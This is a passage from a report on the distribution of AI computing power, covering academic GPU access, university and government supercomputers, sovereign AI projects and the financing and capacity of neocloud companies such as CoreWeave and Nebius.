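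### What a typical researcher has

The oldest of the surveys dates from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) questioned members of the main scientific society for language processing. They received 312 answers, about a quarter of them from industry. In 229 of these, respondents estimated how many GPUs they could use, and 62 per cent of this group put the number below eight. Fifteen people, or 6.6 per cent, could use more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6 per cent of the total of about 11,200 GPUs.

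The 85.6 per cent figure depends on very few answers. The highest was 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total, and colleagues who share a cluster may have counted the same chips twice. The share of respondents with fewer than eight GPUs is more reliable because one extreme answer hardly changes it. More than half of respondents said a lack of compute had prevented them from running an important experiment in the past year.

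Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between academia and industry in the number of GPUs researchers reported. Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference could have been due to chance. The result does not show that the two groups had equal access.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, recruiting them through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth. About 60 per cent were PhD students. The sample is small, and people unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to answer. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while some of the best-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. Forty-one per cent said their institution's cluster could not link several servers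 for one job, which makes it harder to train a model too large for a single server.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. All were about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four, but only about a sixth gave a number. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors and compared their answers with 140 of the papers. In 46 per cent of these cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

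Academics have better chips than they did a few years ago, though not many more of them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and records the largest set of GPUs each one reported. The median set could perform about 91 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the peak speed of four A100s, or about 1.3 H100e. Only 12 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more. The sample includes papers by companies, which tended to report more compute, so the median for academics alone may be lower.

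Access is also uneven between universities. About 71 per cent of the people who used American national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 worked at R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer give these figures without explaining how they were calculated. R1 universities also employ many of the researchers who need such machines, so the figures do not prove that others could not get access. But academics with heavy teaching duties and little administrative help have less time to apply.

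In poorer countries, the shortage can be more basic. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), an interview study, a university teacher says that there is no money to buy enough GPUs and that most of the university's PCs are too old for modern deep learning. A junior developer says they missed a work deadline because they lacked practical experience with GPUs.

### What a few GPUs can train

Most academics use their GPUs to run existing models, train small ones or fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task). Only 17 per cent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents pre-trained models with fewer than a billion weights, which means training them from scratch. The researchers suspected that academics could do more pre-training than they assumed, so they measured how long it would take.

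They chose models whose developers had published the full training recipe, timed a few training steps on different GPUs, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the recipe. They then tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving software methods, along with other methods that only speed up training. One memory-saving method, sharding, divides the model among the GPUs so that none needs a complete copy. This adds communication between GPUs, but it can free enough memory to process more data at once and so speed up training overall.

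Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took three days on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would need 41 days with standard settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best combination of settings. The table gives their best times, in days, for three sizes of Pythia.

| Model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
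| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 170 | 77 | 32 |

These times assume a single uninterrupted run, and nobody trained the models to the end. Research usually needs several runs. Comparing two training methods with three runs each would take four A100s 108 days even for the smallest of these models, far longer than most respondents could keep their chips. All three models are also tiny by the standards of the leading developers. With a few GPUs, academics can therefore study how training works on small models, but they can't tell whether the results hold at much larger scales.

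### The largest university clusters

A few universities have far more than this. Harvard's Kempner Institute runs a cluster of 1,144 GPUs, which its web page, *Kempner AI Cluster*, lists as 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 A100s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, while an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 and an RTX PRO 6000 about half as fast, so the whole cluster equals roughly 950 H100e. Texas A&M spent $45 million on a machine with 760 H200s, or 760 H100e. Florida has only 504 B200s, but each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 1,150 H100e.

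Universities use different tests to advertise their machines, and several claim first place. Texas A&M calls its machine the fastest at an American university based on the Top500 list, which measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has the most powerful AI supercomputer at an American university, according to Digital Watch's *Lincoln Lab launches most powerful AI supercomputer at US university*, with more than 600 GPUs and two "AI exaflops", or two billion billion operations per second. That is over three million billion operations per second per GPU, probably in low-precision arithmetic. Harvard advertises 1.8 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, but its chips could reach only about half of that without a shortcut that skips zeros. Converting these figures to H100e avoids most of these problems.

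The University of Texas at Austin has more than 5,000 GPUs, according to its *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025), but it reserves only about a fifth of them for its Center for Generative AI. Many of the others probably belong to national machines that the university runs, such as Horizon, which the National Science Foundation is funding for researchers across the country. Horizon was due to open in spring 2026, according to *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025) from TACC, the university's computing centre. It is in a commercial data centre owned by the company Sabey. A list of university clusters could therefore include thousands of GPUs under Texas that the university's own researchers have to compete for with researchers elsewhere.

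Even the largest of these clusters are tiny next to those of the leading developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1,500 times as much compute as Florida's new chips provide. A hundred clusters the size of Harvard's would have 95,000 H100e, about half a per cent of all the AI compute sold by that date.

### Why academics train fewer large models

Academics used to train many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, historically important or better than any previous model. It left out models notable only for being widely used, since most of those came from companies. It counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10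 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced 81 per cent.

Joint teams from universities and companies have produced about a fifth of large models since 2012, and the count for academic labs excludes these models. But the decline in purely academic work seems to have continued. Allen and Taufer cite figures for 2024 in which industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models and academia produced none.

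A lack of compute is an obvious explanation, and two other results support it. In 2021, research teams with industry members at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. Besiroglu and colleagues also searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 for words related to compute. When such words became 10 per cent more common in a field, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7 per cent. The word list is crude, since it includes "size", "memory" and "days", but the researchers report that the pattern held when they changed it.

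Neither result shows that compute caused the decline. If a field became profitable, companies would enter it, hire academics and buy chips, and the academic share would fall while compute rose, even if universities had all the chips they wanted. Other possible reasons, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, are that large training runs need specialist engineers, whom few universities employ, and that academics may prefer new questions to small improvements in a well-explored field. They therefore write that the gap in compute "has coincided with" the decline.

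There are some signs that access to compute affects whether researchers train large models. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, was possible because the team could use supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, though it used less than 1 per cent of the compute of industry's largest model. Chinese research organisations have also trained a notable number of large models, but state-backed labs there provide a lot of both compute and money, so it is hard to separate their effects. A better test would compare academics who received a large compute allocation with similar applicants who narrowly missed one.

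Chen and colleagues' results suggest that compute is generally not the main limit on academic influence. From 2020 to 2023, the 20 per cent of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of total capacity but only 27 to 32 per cent of citations. After accounting for a paper's year, topic and similar factors, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in its citation ranking. However, the data cover only published research, so they can't show the value of experiments that academics never tried because they lacked the chips.

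### Checking companies' claims

Besiroglu and colleagues worry about the decline mainly because academics can test companies' models independently. A company may not test its own model enough, since customers struggle to judge the risks, much of the harm may fall on other people, and companies are rewarded for releasing first. Academics have less to lose by publishing bad news, and they tend to be more open. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers introducing new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams released their code 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent for industry teams.

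Academic testing has its own weaknesses. Academics usually can't see how a model behaves with millions of real users, but companies can. A published method for getting round a model's safeguards can also help people who want to misuse the model.

In a 2020 proposal, Brundage, Avin and others urged governments to spend much more on compute for academics so that people with no financial interest could verify companies' claims. They suggested academics could use it to build open alternatives to commercial models, stress-test companies' systems, and check how much compute a published result had required. They expected researchers to increasingly use AI to test AI, which might take a lot of compute, but acknowledged that testing a model may need much less than training it.

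How much compute an academic needs depends on the claim they want to test. To find out whether a chatbot gives biased answers or refuses dangerous requests, a researcher can send it questions over the internet while it runs on the company's chips. The researcher mainly needs permission and money to pay for the answers. A very large automated test may be expensive, but more GPUs on campus would not help because the model doesn't run there.

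Other studies need the model's weights, such as those that examine the calculations inside a model or test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. If the weights are public, a few GPUs are enough for a small model. Sastry and colleagues thought a single copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips, which a campus cluster can supply. Much academic work already uses models with public weights. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in their sample, and only 13 per cent of the papers were about pre-training. But a closed model may behave differently from the open one that academics can study.

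More compute would most help researchers test claims about why a model works. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, researchers credited much of its success to its contrastive loss, a training objective that teaches the model which images and captions belong together. Khandelwal and colleagues recount that controlled experiments about three years later showed the loss mattered less than researchers had thought. Such experiments require training several versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Researchers can do this for small models with four GPUs, and could do it for considerably larger ones with a shared cluster of a thousand.

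No university could check a company's claim by repeating a frontier training run on its own cluster. It would be more practical to use an auditor with access to the company's records and systems. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits where academics can't do enough. They also recommend structured access, in which a company lets researchers study a model under agreed limits without handing over its weights. OpenAI offered academics a programme of this kind for GPT-3.

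Cloud credits and structured access make academics dependent on companies. A researcher whose credits come from Google may hesitate to publish a damaging study of Gemini if the grant is due for renewal. The conflict would be smaller if the study were of an OpenAI model, though Google might still gain from the result. None of these studies measures whether credits change what academics publish. Hao and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the papers that named a type of funder had corporate funding, but most papers named none, and the figure covers grants as well as compute.

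Brundage and others raised a more practical problem: a company may cut its support when it does badly. Companies can also influence research without funding it, by choosing which models to release. The number of NeurIPS papers studying Google's BERT, a language model anyone could download, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

Academics would be more independent if a public body distributed compute credits and companies could not withdraw them in response to an unwelcome result. Access to closed models is harder to protect because only the developer can provide it. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that the National AI Research Resource could write standard rules for such access. They left open how to choose researchers fairly, how to prevent misuse, and how much of a model outsiders should be able to see.

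## Governments and public supercomputers

Public compute could free researchers from relying on companies, but governments now own only a small part of the world's AI hardware. In 2019 governments and universities accounted for about 60 per cent of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 15 per cent, while companies' share had risen from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The rest came from machines with both public and private owners, and from company projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

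### Why the public share fell

Governments kept building, but companies built much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters 2.7-fold. Over six years, public compute therefore grew about 34-fold and private compute almost 390-fold. Starting from a split of 60 to 40, these rates give:

public share after six years = (60 × 1.8⁶) ÷ (60 × 1.8⁶ + 40 × 2.7⁶) ≈ 12 per cent

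The result is close to the 15 per cent in the data, so the difference in growth rates is enough to explain the fall.

Companies' computing capacity grew faster than governments' because companies could earn money from AI. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, a $200 million supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used for many kinds of science. In the early 2020s companies began to train models they could sell. Better models brought in customers and investors, whose money paid for larger clusters. By March 2025 the leading machine was xAI's Colossus, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million each. Governments also tend to build only a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens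 to serve its millions of users.

The true public share is probably well below 15 per cent, because the researchers missed most of the world's capacity and were better at finding public machines. If they found every public machine, the share was 1.5 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, according to its page *GPU clusters*, so there is no later figure from the same method.

The Top500 ranking can understate companies' share of computing power, because they have little reason to enter. Running the ranking test would temporarily interrupt their machines' profitable work. Public institutions ran all of the top five machines in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. China's LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, came first, ahead of El Capitan, Frontier, Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora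 and Europe's JUPITER.

A government can hold compute by owning a machine, funding one that many researchers share, putting money into a company's project, or renting chips from a cloud provider. These arrangements give the government very different powers over what runs on the chips, who may use them and what it can take over in an emergency.

### Machines that governments own

The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, which was the largest known public AI supercomputer in early 2025. Its 44,544 AMD chips equal about 44,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, El Capitan could handle roughly one training run the size of GPT-4's if the department stopped all other work on it. The older Frontier has already trained models with a trillion weights, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

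A government has the most control over supercomputers it owns. The responsible department and its laboratories decide what runs and can turn down any applicant. In an emergency, they can move computing time between projects without having to requisition hardware.

The department has less freedom in how it uses its newest machine, Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 and has more than 4,000 AMD chips. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for the department, gives its peak speed as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches 1,979 teraflops, so Lux equals about 10,000 H100e. AMD paid part of the cost. Half of the machine's time goes to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, and the other half is for paying users. AMD will use some of the paid half for its own development and testing, and will offer some to partners.

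The terms of sale exclude most small users. A buyer must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, where a node-hour is one server with eight GPUs running for an hour. That is enough to run 3,200 GPUs for 18 days. The paid half comes to about 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for at most five such buyers, and fewer once AMD has taken its share. Contracts can last up to five years. The laboratory's staff could physically stop a paying customer's job during a crisis, but this might put the department in breach of contract.

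In return, the department got the machine quickly. It announced Lux in October 2025 and opened it about a year later, though several months behind schedule. Discovery, a larger machine announced at the same time, is not due until 2028.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, plans to share computing power on a larger scale. It is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000, according to its announcement, *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would have 230,000 to 250,000 H100e, more than five times as much as El Capitan. The Department of Energy describes its model as "shared computing power between government and industry", but the announcement does not specify how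 they would divide the time. If companies got half of Solstice, the government's half would still be much larger than any machine it has now.

The laboratory expected to receive Equinox in 2026, but in November 2026 Oak Ridge was still calling Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission, which suggests that Equinox had not yet opened. The US Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two more machines planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

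### Shared research machines

A government can also pay for a machine mainly to give outside researchers time on it. Europe's largest such machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. It has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, or about 24,000 H100e, and cost €273 million to build, install and maintain. Its owners are the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and EuroHPC, a body through which the European Union and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers.

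Several other countries have smaller machines of this type. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 10,752 GH200s in Switzerland's Alps, 6,128 H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0 and 5,448 GH200s in Britain's Isambard-AI. These chips have about the same peak speed as an H100, so each machine's chip count is close to its total in H100e.

The funding body usually sets a public supercomputer's purpose and the rules on who may apply to use it. Reviewers choose among the proposals, and the computing centre runs the jobs. A minister who wants a particular project approved therefore has to change the rules or persuade the people who administer them. The funder can also widen access beyond universities. EuroHPC is setting up 19 "AI factories", which offer free support to start-ups and small firms, along with 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*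 (2026).

In an emergency, public owners can reassign time on a shared machine, but they may have to agree first. Because EuroHPC co-owns JUPITER, the German government probably could not redirect it as easily as the US Department of Energy could redirect El Capitan.

The National AI Research Resource in the United States, which began as a pilot in 2024, mostly allocates time on computers and cloud services contributed by federal agencies and companies, so adding its capacity to theirs would count the same chips twice. The government can direct a federal laboratory to provide more time, but a company that volunteered its chips can withdraw them.

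Britain's programme is the AI Research Resource, whose main machines are Isambard-AI and Dawn. The government wants 420 "AI exaflops" of public compute by 2030, according to an unofficial map, *UK public-sector AI compute*. The map lists Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaflops, or almost 3.9 petaflops per chip. This is about twice the H100's normal 8-bit speed, so the unit probably assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in its calculations. If the government measures the whole target the same way, the 2030 total would be 20 times Isambard-AI, or about 109,000 H100e.

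### Company projects with public money

The European Union's next step relies much more on companies. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). An earlier plan had five sites, and interface, a think tank, reported that each would have at least 100,000 H100e, about four times as much as JUPITER.

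Groups of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and national authorities will buy computing time from the operators. Public authorities will decide who uses the time they buy, while the operators will allocate the rest, within the law and their contracts. Even if governments provide a third of the money, they may not get a third of the computing time, because their share depends on the price they negotiate.

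During a crisis, an operator could refuse to give a government its other customers' computing time. The government would then need a contract clause or a law that gives it priority. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies fulfil defence-related orders before others. It is unclear how far this power would apply to a data centre full of other customers' work. A European government would have to rely on its own emergency laws, and may have less influence if the site is in another member state.

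None of the gigafactories exists yet. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Even under the original timetable, some sites might not have opened until the second half of 2028, because EuroHPC would have chosen the winners around the start of 2027 and each site would have had up to 18 months from signing to begin operating.

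### Cloud time

Renting is the quickest option because the government does not have to build anything. Under the Argonne partnership, Oracle agreed to give the Department of Energy immediate access to Nvidia chips in its cloud while construction went ahead. The Genesis Mission also depends heavily on outside partners, who have contributed $2.5 billion in computing and other technology to its first 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

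India's national AI mission pays part of the price when approved users, such as researchers and start-ups, rent chips owned by private cloud companies. The chips range from H100s to much slower models, so counting them does not give a total in H100e.

A government that rents compute can choose what to run and which researchers to support, but the provider can decline to renew the contract, raise the price or forbid certain uses in its terms. The government keeps no hardware when the contract ends. If it suddenly needs more chips than it has reserved, it must outbid other customers or use emergency powers, which are much weaker against a provider whose headquarters and data centres are abroad.

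### Running machines and announced ones

The table compares several public machines and plans with OpenAI's compute, which Epoch AI estimates was about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. It includes Stargate UAE as an example of a government-backed company project.

| System | Status in November 2026 | H100e | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | Running | 44,000 | 2.5% |
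| JUPITER, Germany | Running | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Alps, Switzerland | Running | 11,000 | 0.6% |
| Lux, United States | Running | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Running | 6,100 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Running | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Equinox, United States | Due in 2026; opening unconfirmed | 23,000–25,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice, United States | Announced | 230,000–250,000 | 14% |
| British public compute | Target for 2030 | 109,000 | 6% |
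| One EU gigafactory | Open for bids | At least 100,000 | At least 6% |
| Stargate UAE | Partly under construction; completion of first stage unconfirmed | 2.5 million (rough guess) | 140% |

The six running machines together have about 100,000 H100e, or 6 per cent of OpenAI's total. The list leaves out some large public machines, including Frontier, Aurora and LineShine, but adding them would not close the gap. The comparison also overstates governments' relative position, because the OpenAI figure is almost a year older than the data on which machines are running. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

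The announced public projects are much larger than existing machines. Solstice, Equinox, the British target and seven gigafactories would total about 1.1 million H100e, or three-fifths of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. However, companies would run most of this compute and sell much of it to private customers. Most of it would also arrive years later, when the leading developers will probably have far more.

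The figure for Stargate UAE is the least reliable. Epoch AI calculated it from the planned power supply and a guess that the site would be finished in 2029. Using the same method, Epoch AI put the full five-gigawatt campus around Stargate UAE at 20 million H100e, as much as all the AI compute chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. These figures estimate how much compute the planned power could support, but there may never be enough money or chips to use all that power.

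### Sovereign AI

Companies also own most "sovereign AI" projects, which are backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that these projects accounted for around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The public share of recorded supercomputer performance happens to be about the same, but it covers machines that governments and universities own, including American ones.

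A government may support a local cloud company by subsidising it, promising to be its customer, or just providing land and electricity. Nvidia may count all of these arrangements as sovereign AI, although they give the government very different rights. The label also has some value for Nvidia, since it suggests to investors that demand extends beyond a few American companies.

Some sovereign AI projects serve leading developers, so it would be a mistake to count all sovereign AI as compute outside those developers. G42 is building Stargate UAE partly for OpenAI, which would increase a leading developer's compute. In France, the cloud company Fluidstack plans a one-gigawatt campus that could increase the compute of a smaller lab, Mistral, which Epoch AI lists as the user.

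Many projects begin with a small part of the capacity they advertise. HUMAIN, a Saudi company with state backing, announced up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the finished project would have 1.5 million H100e, but the first stage is a machine with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s. At Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100e per chip, this comes to 45,000 H100e, or 3 per cent of the estimated total.

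### What a host country controls

A host government can usually stop a data centre more easily than it can use it. At Stargate UAE, for example, the Emirati government could withdraw the site's permits, cut off its power or send police to seize the chips. But to run its own work on the chips, it would need access to the computer systems, engineers who understood them, and a supply of spare parts and software updates. G42 could provide some of this, but American companies are helping to operate the campus and Nvidia supplies the chips. The models would belong to OpenAI, which could keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

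The threat to shut a site down still gives the host some bargaining power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, so losing a one-gigawatt site then would have removed more than half its capacity. The threat weakens as the company grows. If OpenAI's capacity triples again in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, one gigawatt will be less than a fifth of the total. A shutdown would also hurt the host, which would lose income and might struggle to attract another large project.

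The US government has a different kind of power because American companies design most of the best AI chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that it could block sales to foreign projects that threatened the American lead. It could also require buyers to exclude certain users or accept inspections as a condition of sale. In January 2025 it introduced the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have placed conditions on chip exports to countries that were not close allies. It withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but kept the legal power to restrict exports.

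If the United States stopped licensing AI chip exports to a country, the chips already there would keep working. But the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a machine that equalled the world's best when sales stopped would have about a sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later. The ban would do little to stop a government from running existing models in the near term, but would soon make it much harder to train competitive new ones.

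Blocking exports would also hurt the United States, because Nvidia would lose sales and buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. This could make American officials reluctant to cut off a friendly government over a minor dispute. China's experience suggests that a ban would not end public supercomputing, since LineShine reached first place in the Top500 despite years of American export controls. Its rank is weak evidence of its speed on AI work, however, and Pilz and colleagues think the controls have made large AI clusters in China more expensive and limited their number.

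European governments have tried to reduce the risk in the gigafactory plan. Agence Europe reports that the data centres must be in an EU country and that the operators can buy hardware from Europe or from "likeminded" countries. The European Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the operators access to chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. These letters may help if chips are scarce, but they offer little protection against an American export ban, which the companies would have to obey.

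Governments have much more control when a public body also owns and operates the machine. JUPITER has American chips, but European public institutions own it, choose its users and employ the staff who run it. A US export ban would prevent them from replacing its chips with newer American ones, but it would not let the US government decide which jobs the machine runs. However, JUPITER has only 24,000 H100e, while a gigafactory would have at least four times as much compute but leave most decisions to its operator.

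A government that cannot afford to own a large site can still negotiate for some of an owner's rights. It could ask for a fixed share of the computing time, priority in an emergency, and permission to bring in another operator if the first one leaves. It is most likely to get these terms before it grants the land, power connection or subsidy, when the company can't build without its agreement. It also needs to know how much computing capacity is already in the country. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack this information because companies own most of the machines, and suggest requiring companies to report the size of their largest clusters and their total capacity.

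## Smaller cloud companies, smaller labs and other firms

A government that rents AI chips or subsidises a local data centre often deals with a neocloud. Neoclouds probably own most of the compute not owned by hyperscalers, Chinese companies or xAI, but much of it runs the leading developers' work.

### How a neocloud works

A neocloud borrows money, buys chips with it, and rents them out for long enough to repay the loan. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), a report from the investment firm Contrary, describes the usual arrangement. The neocloud first finds a customer who will sign a long contract. It then sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to hold the contract and the chips. Lenders make the loan to this vehicle, and if the neocloud defaults, they can take over the vehicle and collect the rent themselves.

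Lenders care more about the contract than the chips because chips lose value quickly. Most contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the customer pays the agreed price even if it leaves the chips idle. The contract's value therefore depends on the customer's ability to pay. Lenders focus on the finances of the neocloud's customer, and will more readily finance a cluster for a Fortune 500 company than one for a young start-up.

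The length of the contract matters just as much. An H100 rented for about $2.00 an hour in June 2026, or about $17,500 a year if it was never idle. At that rate, one bought at the 2024 price of $30,000 would take about 21 months to earn back its cost, before paying for electricity, staff, the building and interest. Burch and Margulies report that few buyers will sign for more than 12 months. A neocloud with a one-year contract must therefore renew it or find another customer before it can repay its loan.

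It is hard to start a neocloud because many customers want to see the chips installed before they sign, while lenders want a signed contract before they pay for the chips. Newcomers also pay interest of 11 per cent or more, compared with 9 per cent for established neoclouds. Large, reliable customers therefore tend to rent from large neoclouds at lower prices, while start-ups with weak finances pay more to the small providers that will accept them.

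CoreWeave is a large example of this model. At the end of March 2026 it had signed contracts for $98.8 billion of future revenue, according to its quarterly filing. CoreWeave (2026) expected to earn 36 per cent of this in the first two years, 39 per cent in the next two, and the rest over the following three. Customers with such contracts provided 98 per cent of its revenue. By the end of September its backlog, a slightly broader measure, had reached $132.5 billion.

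CoreWeave's debt has also grown. The company owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and had never made a profit, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reported operating income of $207 million but interest costs of $846 million. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its expected revenue for the year.

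Customers and suppliers help pay for this. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave most of its chips, invested $2 billion in the company in January 2026. Nvidia has also agreed to buy $6.3 billion of unsold capacity through April 2032, according to Primary Ignition's *CoreWeave’s Revenue Backlog of $104B Drives a 14% Stock Surge* (2026). That agreement would cover less than 5 per cent of the backlog, so it would not replace a large customer that stopped paying.

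If a neocloud failed, its chips would probably keep running under a new operator, because lenders would want the rental income. In that case, the share of compute outside the hyperscalers would fall only if a hyperscaler bought the chips.

### How much compute neoclouds have

CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of active capacity at the end of 2025 and more than 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September 2026. At the efficiency of its older chips, the larger figure would equal about 1.6 million H100e, and newer chips would make it higher. This is close to what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. CoreWeave has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power in total, most of which does not yet supply any chips.

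Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, is much smaller. Nebius (2026) reported revenue of $980.8 million for the third quarter, about a quarter of CoreWeave's. Its revenue gives a rough idea of its active capacity. CoreWeave earned about $9.2 million a year per active megawatt, according to a calculation by the investor Jim Chanos that IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) quotes. If Nebius earned the same:

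($980.8 million × 4) ÷ $9.2 million per megawatt ≈ 430 megawatts

That would be about 400,000 H100e. The estimate could easily be wrong by a third, because the two companies may charge different prices. Chanos was also betting against CoreWeave's shares, but CoreWeave's published revenue and capacity give almost the same figure. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reports that Nebius has contracted for 4 gigawatts. That is more than nine times its estimated active capacity.

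Other neoclouds are known mainly for their plans. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a commitment by Nscale to supply Microsoft with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equal to about 500,000 H100e, and an order by IREN for 50,000 B300s, or about 120,000 H100e. Neither was listed as running in July 2026. The GB300 belongs to the Grace-Blackwell family. Just under 5 per cent of the Grace-Blackwell chips in the index were in service, and about 80 per cent had only been announced.

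The smallest companies in the market have a few megawatts. Burch and Margulies mention a shoemaker, a whiskey importer and a television production company that have moved into the business. Companies this small can use small amounts of spare power that a hyperscaler would ignore, such as 2 megawatts at a waste-burning plant. At the efficiency of CoreWeave's fleet in 2025, 2 megawatts would run about 1,800 H100e, nearly twice as much as Harvard's Kempner cluster.

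### Leading developers as tenants

CoreWeave depends on a few large customers, though less than it used to. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 the two largest customers provided 45 and 20 per cent. By the third quarter the figures were 30 and 24 per cent, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which took them from CoreWeave's latest filing. Nebius received 33 per cent of its revenue from its largest customer in the same quarter.

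CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letters, and it may give the same letter to a different company in the next filing. Readers therefore can't follow one customer from quarter to quarter or add up the leading developers' shares directly, but they can make a rough estimate in two ways.

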